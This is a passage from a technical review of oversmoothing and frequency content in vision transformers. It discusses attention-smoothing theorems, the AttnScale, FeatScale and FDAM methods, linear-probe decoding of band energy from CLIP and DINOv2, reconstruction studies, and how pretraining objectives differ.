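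A single pass can even create high frequencies. Suppose eight tokens in a row have the values 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. Each odd-numbered token spreads almost all its attention evenly over the left half, and each even-numbered token does the same over the right half. The output is very close to 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the highest frequency that eight tokens can represent. Park and Kim's measure would show a large increase in high-frequency content, while Wang and colleagues' measure would hardly change, because the total variation is almost the same. A second pass brings every token close to 0.5. The theorem is right about the eventual effect of repeated passes, but "low-pass filter" is a misleading name for what the individual passes do.

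### The bound on a single layer

To measure the speed, Wang and colleagues also derived a limit on how much variation between tokens can remain after one attention layer:

$$\|\mathcal{HC}[\mathrm{SA}(X)]\|_F\le\sqrt{\frac{n\,e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}}\;\|W_V\|_2\,\|\mathcal{HC}[X]\|_F$$

$X$ contains all the tokens and channels, and $\mathrm{SA}(X)$ is the output of one attention head. $W_V$ is the value matrix, and its norm $\|W_V\|_2$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a token. $\alpha$ is the largest magnitude among the scores before the softmax, so a high $\alpha$ allows attention to concentrate on a few tokens. The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

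Variation must shrink if the square root times $\|W_V\|_2$ is below one, but the square root alone is never below one. When $\alpha=0$, the fraction is $n/n$ and the bound reduces to $\|W_V\|_2\,\|\mathcal{HC}[X]\|_F$. All the scores are then equal, so attention takes a plain average of all the tokens, every output is identical, and the left side is zero. The attention matrix removes all variation in this case, yet it does nothing to lower the bound.

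For 196 tokens, the square root rises from 1 at $\alpha=0$ to about 2.7 at $\alpha=1$ and 6.5 at $\alpha=2$, and approaches 14 as the scores grow. The bound therefore guarantees shrinkage for all scores only if $\|W_V\|_2$ is below 1/14, or about 0.07.

At the other extreme, the large factor has some justification. If one of 196 tokens has the value 1 and the rest have the value 0, the output depends on how many tokens attend to that one. When half of them attend to it almost entirely and the other half barely do, the output has 98 values near 1 and 98 near 0, and the norm of the non-DC part grows about sevenfold. Attention weights alone can thus increase the variation between tokens in one pass, though they can never increase the range of the token values.

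Wang and colleagues extended the bound to the rest of the transformer layer. With a residual connection, the factor becomes 1 plus a positive number. They take this to mean that residual connections can keep the variation from dying out, but an upper limit above one permits rapid decay just as much as survival. Even so, they conclude that dilution of the high frequencies is "inevitable" as the network gets deeper, arguing that residual connections, multiple heads and MLPs amplify the mean and the variation by the same factor. Park and Kim were more cautious, and noted that the theorem does not guarantee that complete attention blocks are low-pass filters.

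### Two tokens with a residual connection

The residual connection makes a large difference, as an example with two tokens shows. Each token has a single number, and the attention matrix is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

As an example of the situation in the theorem, suppose two tokens start at 10 and 0. One pass gives 8 and 2, and the next gives 6.8 and 3.2. The mean stays at 5, while each pass multiplies the difference between the tokens by 0.6.

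Now let the value matrix be a single weight $h$ and add the residual connection, so that each layer computes $x+hAx$. The layer multiplies the mean by $1+h$ and the difference by $1+0.6h$. Whether the tokens become relatively more alike depends on the ratio of these two factors:

| Layer | Mean multiplied by | Difference multiplied by | Ratio of difference to mean, per layer | Ratio after 12 layers |
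|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 1 | 0.6 | × 0.6 | × 0.002 |
| Residual, h = 1 | 2 | 1.6 | × 0.8 | × 0.07 |
| Residual, h = 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.06 | × 0.96 | × 0.64 |
| Residual, h = −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | × 1.4 | × 57 |

With $h=1$, the difference between tokens grows by 60% per layer, but the mean grows faster, so the features smooth relative to the mean. With $h=0.1$, they also smooth in the limit, but most of the relative difference remains after 12 layers, the depth of ViT-B. With $h=-0.5$, the layer multiplies the mean by 0.5 and the variation by 0.7, so the tokens become relatively more distinct. This contradicts the claim that residual connections amplify the mean and the variation equally.

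In this example, a negative weight increases the ratio only when $h$ is between −1.25 and 0. At $h=-2$, the mean changes sign but keeps its size, while the difference shrinks to a fifth of its size, so the tokens smooth faster than with attention alone.

Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, worked out the general case. They assume that every layer has the same attention matrix $A$ and the same weights. These weights enter through a matrix $H$, which combines the value matrix with the projection that follows it. Each eigenvalue $\lambda^A$ of $A$ belongs to a pattern across the tokens, and each eigenvalue $\lambda^H$ of $H$ to a direction among the channels. A layer with a residual connection multiplies the combination of the two by

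$$1+\lambda^H\lambda^A$$

In the two-token example, $\lambda^A$ is 1 for the mean and 0.6 for the difference, and $\lambda^H$ is $h$. Over many layers, the combination with the largest factor in magnitude outgrows the others. All the tokens converge to the same vector if that combination involves the constant pattern, for which $\lambda^A=1$, but not if it involves the pattern with the smallest $\lambda^A$. Dovonon and colleagues show that the tokens converge when all the eigenvalues of $H$ are positive and do not when they all lie in $[-1, 0)$. Without the residual connection, the tokens always converge, in agreement with Wang and colleagues.

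This analysis shows that, in theory, attention with a residual connection need not oversmooth. Whether it does depends on the weights the network learns. But the analysis describes a simplified network in the limit of infinite depth. It omits the MLPs and layer normalisation, which Dovonon and colleagues couldn't include without further assumptions.

### Measurements on trained networks

Dovonon and colleagues also measured smoothing in pretrained models. They used the ratio of non-DC to DC content, the average similarity between tokens, and the effective rank, which measures how many independent directions the tokens span. In ViT-B, ViT-L, DeiT-B and DeiT3-L, all trained on ImageNet, the ratio fell and the similarity rose with depth, which are both signs of oversmoothing. The effective rank stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models and fell further in the deeper ones. In a ViT-Ti trained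 on CIFAR-100, all three measures moved the opposite way, and tokens became more distinct with depth.

They then broke down the change in the non-DC to DC ratio by type of layer:

| Model | Trained on | Change at attention layers | Change at MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti | CIFAR-100 | −0.165 | +0.425 |
| ViT-S | ImageNet | −0.123 | +0.175 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | −0.535 | +0.061 |
| DeiT-B | ImageNet | −0.961 | +0.258 |
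| ViT-L | ImageNet | +0.008 | +0.624 |
| DeiT3-L | ImageNet | −1.012 | −0.604 |

Attention lowers the ratio in five of the six models and leaves it almost unchanged in ViT-L. MLP layers raise it in every model except DeiT3-L. Park and Kim's zigzag therefore holds up fairly well on other models and with a broader definition of high frequency.

The CIFAR model is the only network in the table whose tokens became more distinct with depth. Its attention layers still smoothed the tokens, and the increase came from the MLPs, which the eigenvalue theory leaves out. The model is therefore a counterexample to the claim that transformers inevitably oversmooth, but it isn't evidence that the theory's mechanism made the tokens more distinct.

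Dovonon and colleagues tested the theory more directly by training networks whose $H$ had eigenvalues confined to one range, from −1 to 0 in a "sharpening" version and from 0 to 1 in a "smoothing" version. On CIFAR-100 the results matched the theory, with attention layers raising the ratio by 0.418 in the sharpening ViT-Ti and lowering it by 0.121 in the smoothing one. On ImageNet the constraint had little effect on the ratio across the whole network, and the small changes at the attention layers of ViT-S were the opposite of those predicted, at −0.048 for sharpening and +0.043 for smoothing. Dovonon and colleagues suspect layer normalisation, which multiplies each channel by a learned weight before attention. If those weights are negative, they reverse the sign of $h$ and turn sharpening into smoothing.

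Other measurements also show that features in ImageNet transformers become smoother with depth. Wang and colleagues found that the non-DC share of DeiT's feature maps fell in the deeper layers, and fell faster in a 24-layer version than in a 12-layer one. In *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer*, Lee, Hur and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in high-frequency amplitude, though it was slower in the early layers. They attribute this to the early layers behaving like convolutions, with each patch attending mostly to its neighbours.

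Wang and colleagues' demonstration of exponential decay is less relevant to working models. They deleted the residual connections from a trained DeiT-S, and the variation between tokens then collapsed at the rate they expected from the theory. But the network had been trained with those connections, and Wang and colleagues note that a transformer fails to train at all without them.

Relative smoothing thus seems to be common in transformers trained on ImageNet. The theorem doesn't explain why, because it applies to attention without the residual connection. An explanation would have to account for the trained weights, including those in the MLPs and normalisation layers.

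### What smoothing means for fine image detail

The theorem is about differences between patches, so a vision transformer that meets its conditions could lose coarse image content while keeping a fine pattern. For instance, the 56-cycle stripes in the aliasing example produce identical tokens before the network adds position embeddings. Averaging identical tokens doesn't change them, so attention could repeat forever without weakening the signal. A bright sky over dark ground is about the coarsest content a photograph can have, but it makes the upper tokens differ from the lower ones, and endless attention would erase that difference.

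Most fine detail is less regular than stripes. In the photo of the dog on a lawn, complete smoothing would give every token the average value of the channel that responds to fur. The network would lose the location of the fur but keep a measure of how much there was, which may be enough to label the picture "dog".

Averaging all the tokens can improve classification. Park and Kim trained a ViT on CIFAR-100 whose classifier received the average of the final tokens instead of the CLS token, and accuracy rose by 2.7 percentage points. This average is the DC component, with all variation between tokens removed. A classifier can evidently do without that variation in the last layer, provided that earlier layers have already turned the useful detail into features that survive averaging. A segmentation network, however, needs distinct tokens because it labels each region of an image.

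A falling ratio of non-DC to DC content is also weak evidence that information has been lost. Suppose two tokens have two channels each. Both tokens are at 1 in the first channel, and they are at +1 and −1 in the second, so the ratio starts at 1. The value weight is 1 for the first channel and 0 for the second. After 12 layers with residual connections, the first channel grows to 4,096 while the second is unchanged. The ratio drops to 1/4,096, which looks like extreme oversmoothing, yet a linear probe could still recover the original difference exactly. Layer normalisation would complicate this in a real network, because it rescales each token by its overall size and would make the second channel very small. Testing whether later layers retain fine detail therefore requires decoding experiments, such as those on CLIP and DINOv2.

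The theorem shows only that a deep stack of attention layers with no residual connections would lose the differences between patches, including any fine detail the network represents through those differences. It doesn't follow that attention blurs the image, or that this kind of blurring explains ViT-B's low accuracy on high-pass photographs.

### Networks modified to preserve variation between tokens

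If smoothing harms vision transformers, reducing it should improve them. Wang and colleagues proposed two small changes. The first, AttnScale, splits each attention matrix into a plain average and a remainder, and gives the remainder an adjustable weight:

$$\hat{A}=\frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T+(1+\omega)\left(A-\frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T\right)$$

The matrix $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T$ has a 1 in every position. Each head in each layer learns its own $\omega$, starting from zero, which adds fewer than 100 parameters to a 12-layer DeiT-S. In the two-token example, the new matrix multiplies the difference between the tokens by $0.6(1+\omega)$, so an $\omega$ of about 0.67 would cancel the smoothing. The second change, FeatScale, splits the output of the attention block into its mean and the rest, then gives each part a learned weight for every channel, instead of changing the attention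 matrix.

The table gives ImageNet accuracy with two baselines, one from models that Wang and colleagues trained themselves and one from previously reported results.

| Model | Layers | Baseline (own training) | Baseline (reported) | With AttnScale | With FeatScale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 12 | 79.8% | 79.9% | 80.7% | 80.9% |
| DeiT-S | 24 | 80.5% | 81.0% | 81.1% | 81.3% |
| CaiT-S | 24 | 82.6% | 82.7% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
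| Swin-S | 24 | 83.0% | 83.0% | 83.4% | 83.5% |

Every model improved by 0.4 to 1.1 points over Wang and colleagues' own baselines. As expected, the learned weights amplified the variation between tokens, and they did so more strongly in deeper layers.

The pattern across depths is harder to reconcile with oversmoothing. If oversmoothing gets worse as layers accumulate, the methods should help a 24-layer network more than a 12-layer one. In DeiT-S they helped less, with gains of 0.6 and 0.8 points at 24 layers, compared with 0.9 and 1.1 at 12. Measured against the higher reported baseline, the gains at 24 layers are only 0.1 and 0.3 points, which could easily come from chance variation between training runs. The methods may well be useful, but these results don't show that they work by fixing oversmoothing.

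*Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation for Dense Prediction* (Chen, Gu and Fu, 2025) extends this idea with FDAM, a method for tasks such as segmentation and object detection. FDAM treats the attention weights as a low-pass filter and subtracts them from a filter that passes everything, which gives a complementary high-pass filter. In the two-token example, this high-pass filter removes the mean and multiplies the difference by 0.4. A small convolutional layer sets the mix of the two filters at each position. Another module applies a Fourier transform to the feature map and rescales its frequency bands separately, using weights that depend on the input. Unlike AttnScale and FeatScale, FDAM can therefore scale a gentle slope across the token grid differently from a checkerboard.

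The gains are larger than on ImageNet classification. Chen and colleagues compared several methods on ADE20K, a dataset for labelling every pixel of a scene, using a small DeiT as the backbone. Scores are the mean overlap between predicted and true regions, where 100 is perfect.

| Method | Score on ADE20K | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T, unmodified | 35.7 | – |
| AttnScale | 36.8 | +1.1 |
| FeatScale | 37.0 | +1.3 |
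| NeuTRENO (a 2023 method that penalises loss of token detail) | 37.2 | +1.5 |
| FDAM | 38.3 | +2.6 |

FDAM increased the parameter count only from 6.7 to 6.9 million. It added 2.4 points to the ADE20K score of SegFormer, a transformer built for segmentation. On the COCO dataset, it raised Mask DINO's average precision by 1.6 points for detecting objects and 1.4 for outlining them. These gains make sense because the tasks require differences between tokens that image classification can do without.

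The theory behind FDAM is weaker than its results. Chen and colleagues illustrate the loss of high frequencies with a stack of 12 pure attention layers, with no residual connections or MLPs to counteract it. Their derivation also assumes that attention multiplies each token-grid frequency by its own factor. This holds for a convolution, which uses the same weights at every position, but attention weights differ from token to token, so a pattern at one frequency can come out at another, as in the example with eight tokens. The comparison in the table also doesn't separate the effect of the frequency bands from that of the added convolution. Local processing helped in other vision transformers, such as ConViT-B, without any explicit handling of frequency.

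Lee and colleagues used the same split of the attention matrix to reduce the computation transformers need, by cutting the number of tokens. Their method keeps the tokens that contribute most to the high-frequency part of the output and merges the rest into one or a few average tokens. In the standard setting, it removes 30% of the tokens at each of three layers, leaving about a third. To check the selection, they ranked tokens by their high-frequency contribution and added random noise to either the top or the bottom quarter. Noise in the top quarter reduced accuracy more.

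But the frequency interpretation adds little to this selection rule. The method ranks tokens by their average weight in the matrix $A-\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T/n$, which subtracts the same constant, $1/n$, from every attention weight. This gives the same order as ranking tokens by how much attention they receive. The noise test may show only that noise harms a network's performance more when it affects the tokens that receive the most attention.

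## Decoding frequency content from the hidden layers of CLIP and DINOv2

The smoothing theorem does not establish how much fine image detail a transformer's later layers still hold. To study this, Kitessa and Zhao fitted linear probes to the features of two CLIP models and DINOv2. Although these features come from inside the network, they measured frequency on the image pixels.

### Twelve bands and four stages

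Kitessa and Zhao took 10,000 images each from ImageNet and COCO, converted them to greyscale, applied the Hann window and computed the DFT. They removed the DC component and divided the rest of the spectrum into 12 rings, equally spaced on a logarithmic scale. In a 224-pixel image these run from 1 cycle per image to the corner of the spectrum at about 158, and each ring is about 0.6 octaves wide. For each image and each ring $\Omega_k$, the number to predict is the ring's share of the energy:

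$$E_k=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega_k}P(i,j)}{\sum_{(i,j)\ne \text{DC}}P(i,j)}$$

$P$ is the power of each coefficient. The features came from four stages of each network:

| Stage | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stem | Average of the patch embeddings | Average of the patch embeddings |
| Middle | CLS token | Average of the patch tokens |
| Last layer | CLS token | Average of the patch tokens |
| Output | CLS token after projection | CLS token of the last layer |

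The projection is the learned matrix that maps CLIP's image vector into the space shared with captions. It reduces the vector from 1,024 numbers to 768 in CLIP ViT-L/14, and from 768 to 512 in CLIP ViT-B/32. The location of the middle stage in ViT-B/32 is unclear because the paper's formula gives layer 6 of 12, but its list of stages gives block 11 for both CLIP models.

### Accessibility and Residual Spectral Loss

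For every band and stage, Kitessa and Zhao fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) on 8,000 images and tested it on the other 2,000. The accessibility $\alpha_k(z)$ of band $k$ in the features $z$ is the correlation between the predicted and true energy shares of the test images. A value of 1 means a perfect increasing linear relation between the two, and 0 means no linear relation.

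The Spectral Decay Rate (SDR) compares a stage with the last layer, $z_V$:

$$\text{SDR}_k(z)=\frac{\alpha_k(z_V)-\alpha_k(z)}{\alpha_k(z_V)}$$

If accessibility is 0.50 at the last layer and 0.40 at the output, the SDR of the output is 0.2, a 20% loss. A negative SDR means the band is easier to read at that stage than at the last layer.

Some loss is likely whenever a projection shortens a vector, whatever the projection has learned. To estimate this loss, Kitessa and Zhao replaced CLIP's projection with 20 random ones of the same size and averaged their SDRs. Residual Spectral Loss (RSL) is what remains after subtracting that average:

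$$\text{RSL}_k(z)=\text{SDR}_k(z)-\overline{\text{SDR}}_k^{\,\text{rand}}$$

An RSL of zero at the output means the learned projection loses as much as a random one, and a positive value means it loses more.

### The peak in the middle layers

The table gives accessibility on ImageNet, averaged over the 12 bands. The results on COCO follow the same order.

| Model | Stem | Middle | Last layer | Output |
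|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.331 | 0.714 | 0.520 | 0.518 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.260 | 0.761 | 0.568 | 0.562 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.375 | 0.754 | 0.595 | 0.508 |

Accessibility at least doubles between the stem and the middle, then falls by 21% to 27% by the last layer. The paper's list of contributions places the largest losses "at intermediate layers", but the table shows that accessibility is highest there in all three models. The statement would be right if it referred to the losses between the middle and last layers.

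CLIP's projection loses almost no information about the energy shares. Its RSL stays within about 0.035 of zero in every band and is not consistently positive or negative. The published averages imply that random projections lose only 2% or 3%, so these shares are easy to preserve in a shorter vector. Still, the result is good evidence that CLIP doesn't discard them when it maps images into the space shared with text.

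In DINOv2, accessibility at the output is lower in every band, with RSL between about 0.10 and 0.22. The loss is largest at low to middle frequencies. Kitessa and Zhao resampled the test images 1,000 times to estimate uncertainty, and all 12 losses were statistically significant.

DINOv2 has no projection, so its random baseline is a rotation that keeps all 768 dimensions. A rotation doesn't change how well ridge regression performs, because rotating the weights in the same way gives the same predictions and the same penalty. The baseline loss is therefore zero, and RSL equals SDR for DINOv2. The published numbers are consistent with this, since the average accessibilities give the stem an SDR of (0.595 − 0.375)/0.595 = 0.370, and the reported RSL is 0.371.

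### Why a linear probe does poorly at the stem

Kitessa and Zhao attribute the low scores at the stem to how little of the image a single patch covers. They also consider the scores consistent with a patch embedding that acts as a low-pass filter, but the probe would do poorly at the stem even if the embedding preserved every pixel.

The reason is that energy depends on the square of the pixel values, while the patch embedding is linear in them. Suppose a feature equals the amplitude $a$ of one wave, where $a$ changes sign when the light and dark stripes swap places. The wave's energy is $a^2$. If $a$ and $-a$ are equally common, the correlation between $a$ and $a^2$ is exactly zero, even though $a$ determines $a^2$.

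If a later layer computes $|a|$, a simple nonlinear function, and $a$ follows a bell curve centred on zero, the correlation with $a^2$ rises from 0 to 0.94. Accessibility is now nearly perfect, even though $|a|$ holds less information than $a$ because it lacks the sign. We would therefore expect a rise from stem to middle from nonlinear layers in general. A network with random weights would have shown how much of the rise depends on training, but the study didn't include one.

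Averaging the patches makes it even harder to decode frequency content from the stem. CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2 have a 16 × 16 grid of patches. A wave of 5 cycles per image reaches neighbouring patches at different points in its cycle, so it cancels out in the average. Only waves that look the same in every patch remain, and their frequencies along both axes are multiples of 16. They account for 1 in 256 of the coefficients, and apart from the DC component, none is below 16 cycles per image.

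It is therefore odd that the stem did best on the lowest band, with an accessibility of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. The Hann window may be responsible. It darkens the borders, which adds a low-frequency pattern even to a plain grey picture, and all of that pattern's energy outside the DC component falls in the lowest band. Subtracting the mean before applying the window would prevent this pattern, but the paper's formulas don't include that step.

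If the code omits it too, the effect is large. For a photograph with a mean brightness of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.23, roughly the ImageNet averages, about two thirds of the "non-DC" energy would come from the mean. The mean brightness can be computed exactly from the average patch, so a linear probe could use it to predict the lowest band's share. Brightness would also affect the other 11 shares, because all 12 are divided by the same total.

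Some of the differences between stages could also reflect the size of the features. The ridge penalty discourages the large weights that small features need. Its strength was the same at every stage, and the paper doesn't mention rescaling the features.

Kitessa and Zhao acknowledge that linear probes measure only linearly accessible information, and that nonlinear structure may differ. They also note that the study is observational, that greyscale images omit colour and ring-shaped frequency bands omit direction, and that they tested only vision transformers on natural images.

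### Energy, content and image category

The probe predicts only how much energy a band holds, which is far less information than the band contains. In the ring from 68 to 104 cycles, that one number summarises about 19,000 coefficients. Energy also leaves out phase, and therefore the position of the detail. High accessibility in the top bands therefore doesn't mean that the network could reproduce the fur on a dog, or even locate it.

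The 12 shares aren't independent either. If each photograph's power spectrum followed a power law exactly, its slope would determine all 12. A network that encoded only whether a picture is smooth or busy overall would then have some accessibility in every band. This may be why accessibility falls by about the same amount across the spectrum between the middle and last layers.

The probes could also be inferring the energy shares from an image's category. Photographs of forests tend to have more fine detail than photographs of clear skies, so a probe could predict the shares fairly well from a feature that only indicated "forest". Kitessa and Zhao didn't control for this. They could have tested for it on ImageNet by predicting the shares from the class labels alone, or by checking whether the probes still work within a class.

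Category can't be the whole explanation, however, because it becomes easier to decode with depth. In *Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space* (2026), a linear probe's ImageNet accuracy rose from 6.5% at the first layer of DINOv3-L, a successor to DINOv2, to 83.6% at the last. If the energy probes relied mainly on category, their accuracy should also have kept rising instead of peaking in the middle layers. Category could still account for much of their remaining accuracy at the output.

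*Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (Drexlin, Hense and Dippel, 2026) reports the closest published measurement of actual content. It uses ridge regression to predict an image's cosine-transform coefficients from the last layer of DINOv2. These coefficients are signed and linear in the pixels, so the objection about squares doesn't apply. The score, $R^2$, is the share of the variance that the probe predicts in new images.

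Decoding from the averaged patch tokens gave an $R^2$ of 0.735 for the mean colour but only 0.038 for the low-frequency coefficients above DC. Kitessa and Zhao's correlation of 0.595 at the same stage corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.35. The two studies used different versions of DINOv2 and different images, but the contrast is what one would expect if averaged tokens preserve the amount of detail much better than its arrangement.

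Drexlin and colleagues also gave the probe all 256 patch tokens in order, so that it had access to their positions:

| Content to predict | $R^2$ from all patch tokens |
|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.573 |
| Very low frequencies | 0.464 |
| Low frequencies | 0.161 |
| Middle frequencies | 0.005 |
| High frequencies | −0.002 |

The scores near zero don't prove that the finer content is missing. The 256 tokens contain 196,608 numbers per image, and the experiment had only 5,000 images, too few for a linear probe to learn a reliable rule for every coefficient. The decline with frequency still shows which content is easiest to find with limited data. The mean colour scores lower here than with averaged tokens, but Drexlin and colleagues caution that the two experiments used different fitting procedures.

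### DINOv2's change of pooling

For CLIP, the last two stages are the same CLS token before and after a matrix multiplication, so comparing them isolates the effect of the projection. For DINOv2, they are the average patch token and the CLS token, both taken from the same layer. The drop from 0.595 to 0.508 shows that these energy shares are decoded better from the average patch token than from the CLS token. It doesn't measure a loss between successive steps, because the network doesn't compute the CLS token from the average of the final patch tokens.

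Averaging suits this task particularly well because band energy, like the average of a texture channel, sums detail from the whole image. The CLS token can weight some patches more than others. In a photo of a dog on a lawn, it might give more weight to the dog, even though most of the fine detail is in the grass.

Comparing last-layer CLS tokens removes most of the apparent difference between the model families. On ImageNet, accessibility is 0.508 in DINOv2, 0.520 in CLIP ViT-L/14 and 0.568 in CLIP ViT-B/32. On COCO, DINOv2, at 0.553, falls between the two CLIP models. Kitessa and Zhao suggest that pooling matters more than projection for what a representation retains. That may be right, but a proper test would also measure CLIP's averaged patch tokens and DINOv2's CLS token at the middle layer.

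### Reconstructing the image

In research on image generation, several groups have trained decoders to reconstruct the original image from a frozen encoder's patch tokens. They score the reconstruction by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the pixel errors are smaller. An error of about 10% of the brightness range gives 20 decibels (dB), and 1% gives 40 dB.

In *UniSpace*, Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2026) reconstructed images from different depths of SigLIP2, an image-and-text model similar to CLIP. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) did the same with two sizes of DINOv3. The table shows both papers' results along with those of Drexlin and colleagues.

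| Encoder | Features decoded | PSNR | Typical pixel error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 | Patch embedding | 39.3 dB | 1% | Yan and colleagues |
| SigLIP2 | Last layer | 21.0 dB | 9% | Yan and colleagues |
| DINOv3-S | Layer 1 | 30.2 dB | 3% | *Generation as Reverse Encoding* |
| DINOv3-S | Layer 3 | 28.3 dB | 4% | *Generation as Reverse Encoding* |
| DINOv3-S | Layer 5 | 25.5 dB | 5% | *Generation as Reverse Encoding* |
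| DINOv3-L | Last layer | 19.9 dB | 10% | *Generation as Reverse Encoding* |
| DINOv2-B | Last layer | 19.5 dB | 11% | Drexlin and colleagues |

The decoders differ between studies, so small gaps between encoders mean little, but within each study reconstructions get worse in deeper layers. Kitessa and Zhao found the opposite trend for accessibility in the early layers. It was lowest at the patch embedding, from which the image can be reconstructed almost perfectly. In DINOv3-S, reconstruction is already much worse by layer 5, which is about the depth where the energy shares were easiest to read in DINOv2.

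The two results are compatible because the decoders could apply nonlinear functions to every patch token, while the probes applied a linear rule to a single vector. One plausible explanation is that the early layers convert the exact arrangement of pixels into measures of how much texture of each kind is present, which would make energy easier to read and the original pixels harder to recover. In any case, low accessibility at the stem can't mean that the patch embedding has discarded the detail.

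The transformer blocks can evidently carry much more fine detail than they normally do, so the loss of detail in reconstructions from the last layer depends on what the trained patch embedding passes to the blocks. When Yan and colleagues replaced SigLIP2's patch embedding with a random matrix and left the other layers frozen, reconstruction from the last layer improved from 21.0 to 24.7 dB. They also trained a new patch embedding for reconstruction and ran it alongside the original one through the same kind of frozen blocks. With DINOv2-B, this reached 30.8 dB, compared with 18.9 dB for a decoder that used only the ordinary final tokens.

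Earlier layers also retain detail that is hard to recover from the final layer. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) summed the outputs of an encoder's last several layers and decoded the result. This greatly improved reconstruction without further training of the encoder.

PSNR doesn't show which frequencies are missing, though. Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so those dominate the score. With the exponent of 2.46 reported for ImageNet, a decoder that perfectly reproduced everything up to about 16 cycles per image, and nothing above, would score around 20 dB. A decoder with some errors at every frequency could get the same score. *DINO-Tok* (2025) reported that images decoded from the last layer of a frozen DINO model lacked fine texture and also had shifted colours, which are a low-frequency error.

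Many of these decoders also learn to produce realistic pictures, so they may add texture that the features don't specify. Reconstruction quality also depends on the size of the training set. *Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space* obtained 28.1 dB from the last layer of DINOv3-L, far above the 19.9 dB in the table, but it fitted its decoder to the same few images that it reconstructed.

Comparisons between CLIP and DINOv2 are less settled. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) trained an image generator on each model's patch tokens. Less blurred input made the generated images more realistic with DINOv2 but barely changed them with CLIP. The study concludes that CLIP's patch tokens hold less fine detail. This fits the finding in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) that DINOv2 features support better classification of high-pass images, but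 the generator may also have failed to use detail that was present in CLIP's tokens. In *Readout Representation* (2025), a method that worked on other models often produced a single-colour image from CLIP's features, even those from early layers. This is more likely a failure of the method than evidence that CLIP's features had lost the image content.

Two other studies measured how the features themselves vary in frequency across the token grid. In *The Prism Hypothesis*, Fan, Diao and colleagues (2025) found that DINOv2 and CLIP tokens have relatively less energy at middle and high frequencies than the features of an autoencoder trained to reproduce pixels. They take this as evidence that the autoencoder retains more fine detail. The reconstruction results support that conclusion, but the spectra alone don't, since a channel that detects a fine texture such as fur can vary slowly across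 the grid. *HAFI-VLM* (2026) measured these spectra layer by layer in CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised transformer. Each model had its own profile, which hardly changed between six sets of test images as different as textures and printed text. The profile therefore probably reflects how the network processes images more than how much detail it has kept from any one of them.

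## How the pretraining objective changes which frequencies are usable

CLIP, DINOv2 and supervised vision transformers have nearly the same architecture, so most of the differences between their features must come from training. One likely cause is the pretraining objective, the task a network learns before being adapted to a particular use. Some studies of objectives measure image frequency and others measure token-grid frequency, and these two measures can give opposite impressions of the same kind of model.

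### What each objective rewards

Contrastive learning starts with two randomly altered copies of each training image, called views, which might differ in cropping and colour. The network turns each view into a single vector. If $z$ and $z^+$ are the vectors for two views of the same image, the usual loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(z\cdot z^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z\cdot z_j/\tau)}$$

The sum runs over $z^+$ and the vectors of other images, and the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss separates close matches from distant ones. The loss is small when $z$ is much closer to $z^+$ than to the other vectors, so training favors features that identify an image and remain after the alterations.

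Image-text training, the method behind CLIP, replaces the second view of each image with a caption. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) points out that CLIP otherwise uses the same contrastive algorithm as SimCLR, which trains only on images. Training with the caption "a dog on a lawn" rewards the network for recognising the dog and the lawn, but not for encoding the pattern of the fur. A caption that names the breed or quotes a sign in the background may require finer detail.

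Masked image modelling hides some patches and trains the network to predict them from the rest. The network needs a different prediction for each hidden patch, so it has to keep its tokens distinct. The objective may still give little reward for fine image detail. If the loss is the squared pixel error, low image frequencies dominate it because they have most of the power, so a network can do fairly well by predicting blurred patches.

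Self-distillation, the method behind DINO, trains a student network to match its teacher's output across different crops of an image. The student must therefore produce matching features for a dog's fur in a wide crop and a close one, even though the fur's spatial frequency may differ severalfold between them.

An objective can also target image frequency directly. In masked frequency modelling, the network receives an image with some frequencies removed and learns to predict them. *Frequency-Guided Masking for Enhanced Vision Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) builds on this method.

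### Contrastive learning and masked image modelling compared

Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, compared two ViT-B/16 models pretrained on ImageNet without labels, one with MoCo v3, a contrastive method, and the other with SimMIM, a form of masked image modelling. The models therefore shared an architecture, patch size and training images, but each followed its own official training recipe.

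Park and colleagues used Park and Kim's measure to compare the amplitude at the highest token-grid frequency with the DC component in each layer. This relative amplitude was clearly lower for MoCo, a contrastive method, than for SimMIM, a masked image modelling method, though they published the values only as curves. They concluded that contrastive learning "exploits" low frequencies and masked image modelling high ones.

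Their attention measurements suggest a reason for the difference. They calculated how much a token's attention weights depend on which token is attending:

$$\frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

Here $q$ is the attending token, $k$ is the token it attends to, $I$ is their mutual information and $H$ is entropy. The score is 0 if all tokens have identical attention weights, and 1 if each token attends only to its own distinct token. In the later layers, the score was much lower for MoCo than for SimMIM. Nearly all of MoCo's tokens attended to the same places, often the outline of the main object.

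When every token has the same attention weights, attention adds the same vector to all of them, which changes only the DC component. Suppose two tokens have values of 10 and 0, and each attends equally to both. With a value weight of 1 and a residual connection, the layer adds 5 to each, producing 15 and 5. The difference is still 10, but its ratio to the mean has fallen from 2 to 1. MoCo's low relative amplitude could therefore come largely from a growing mean, with little loss of the differences between patches.

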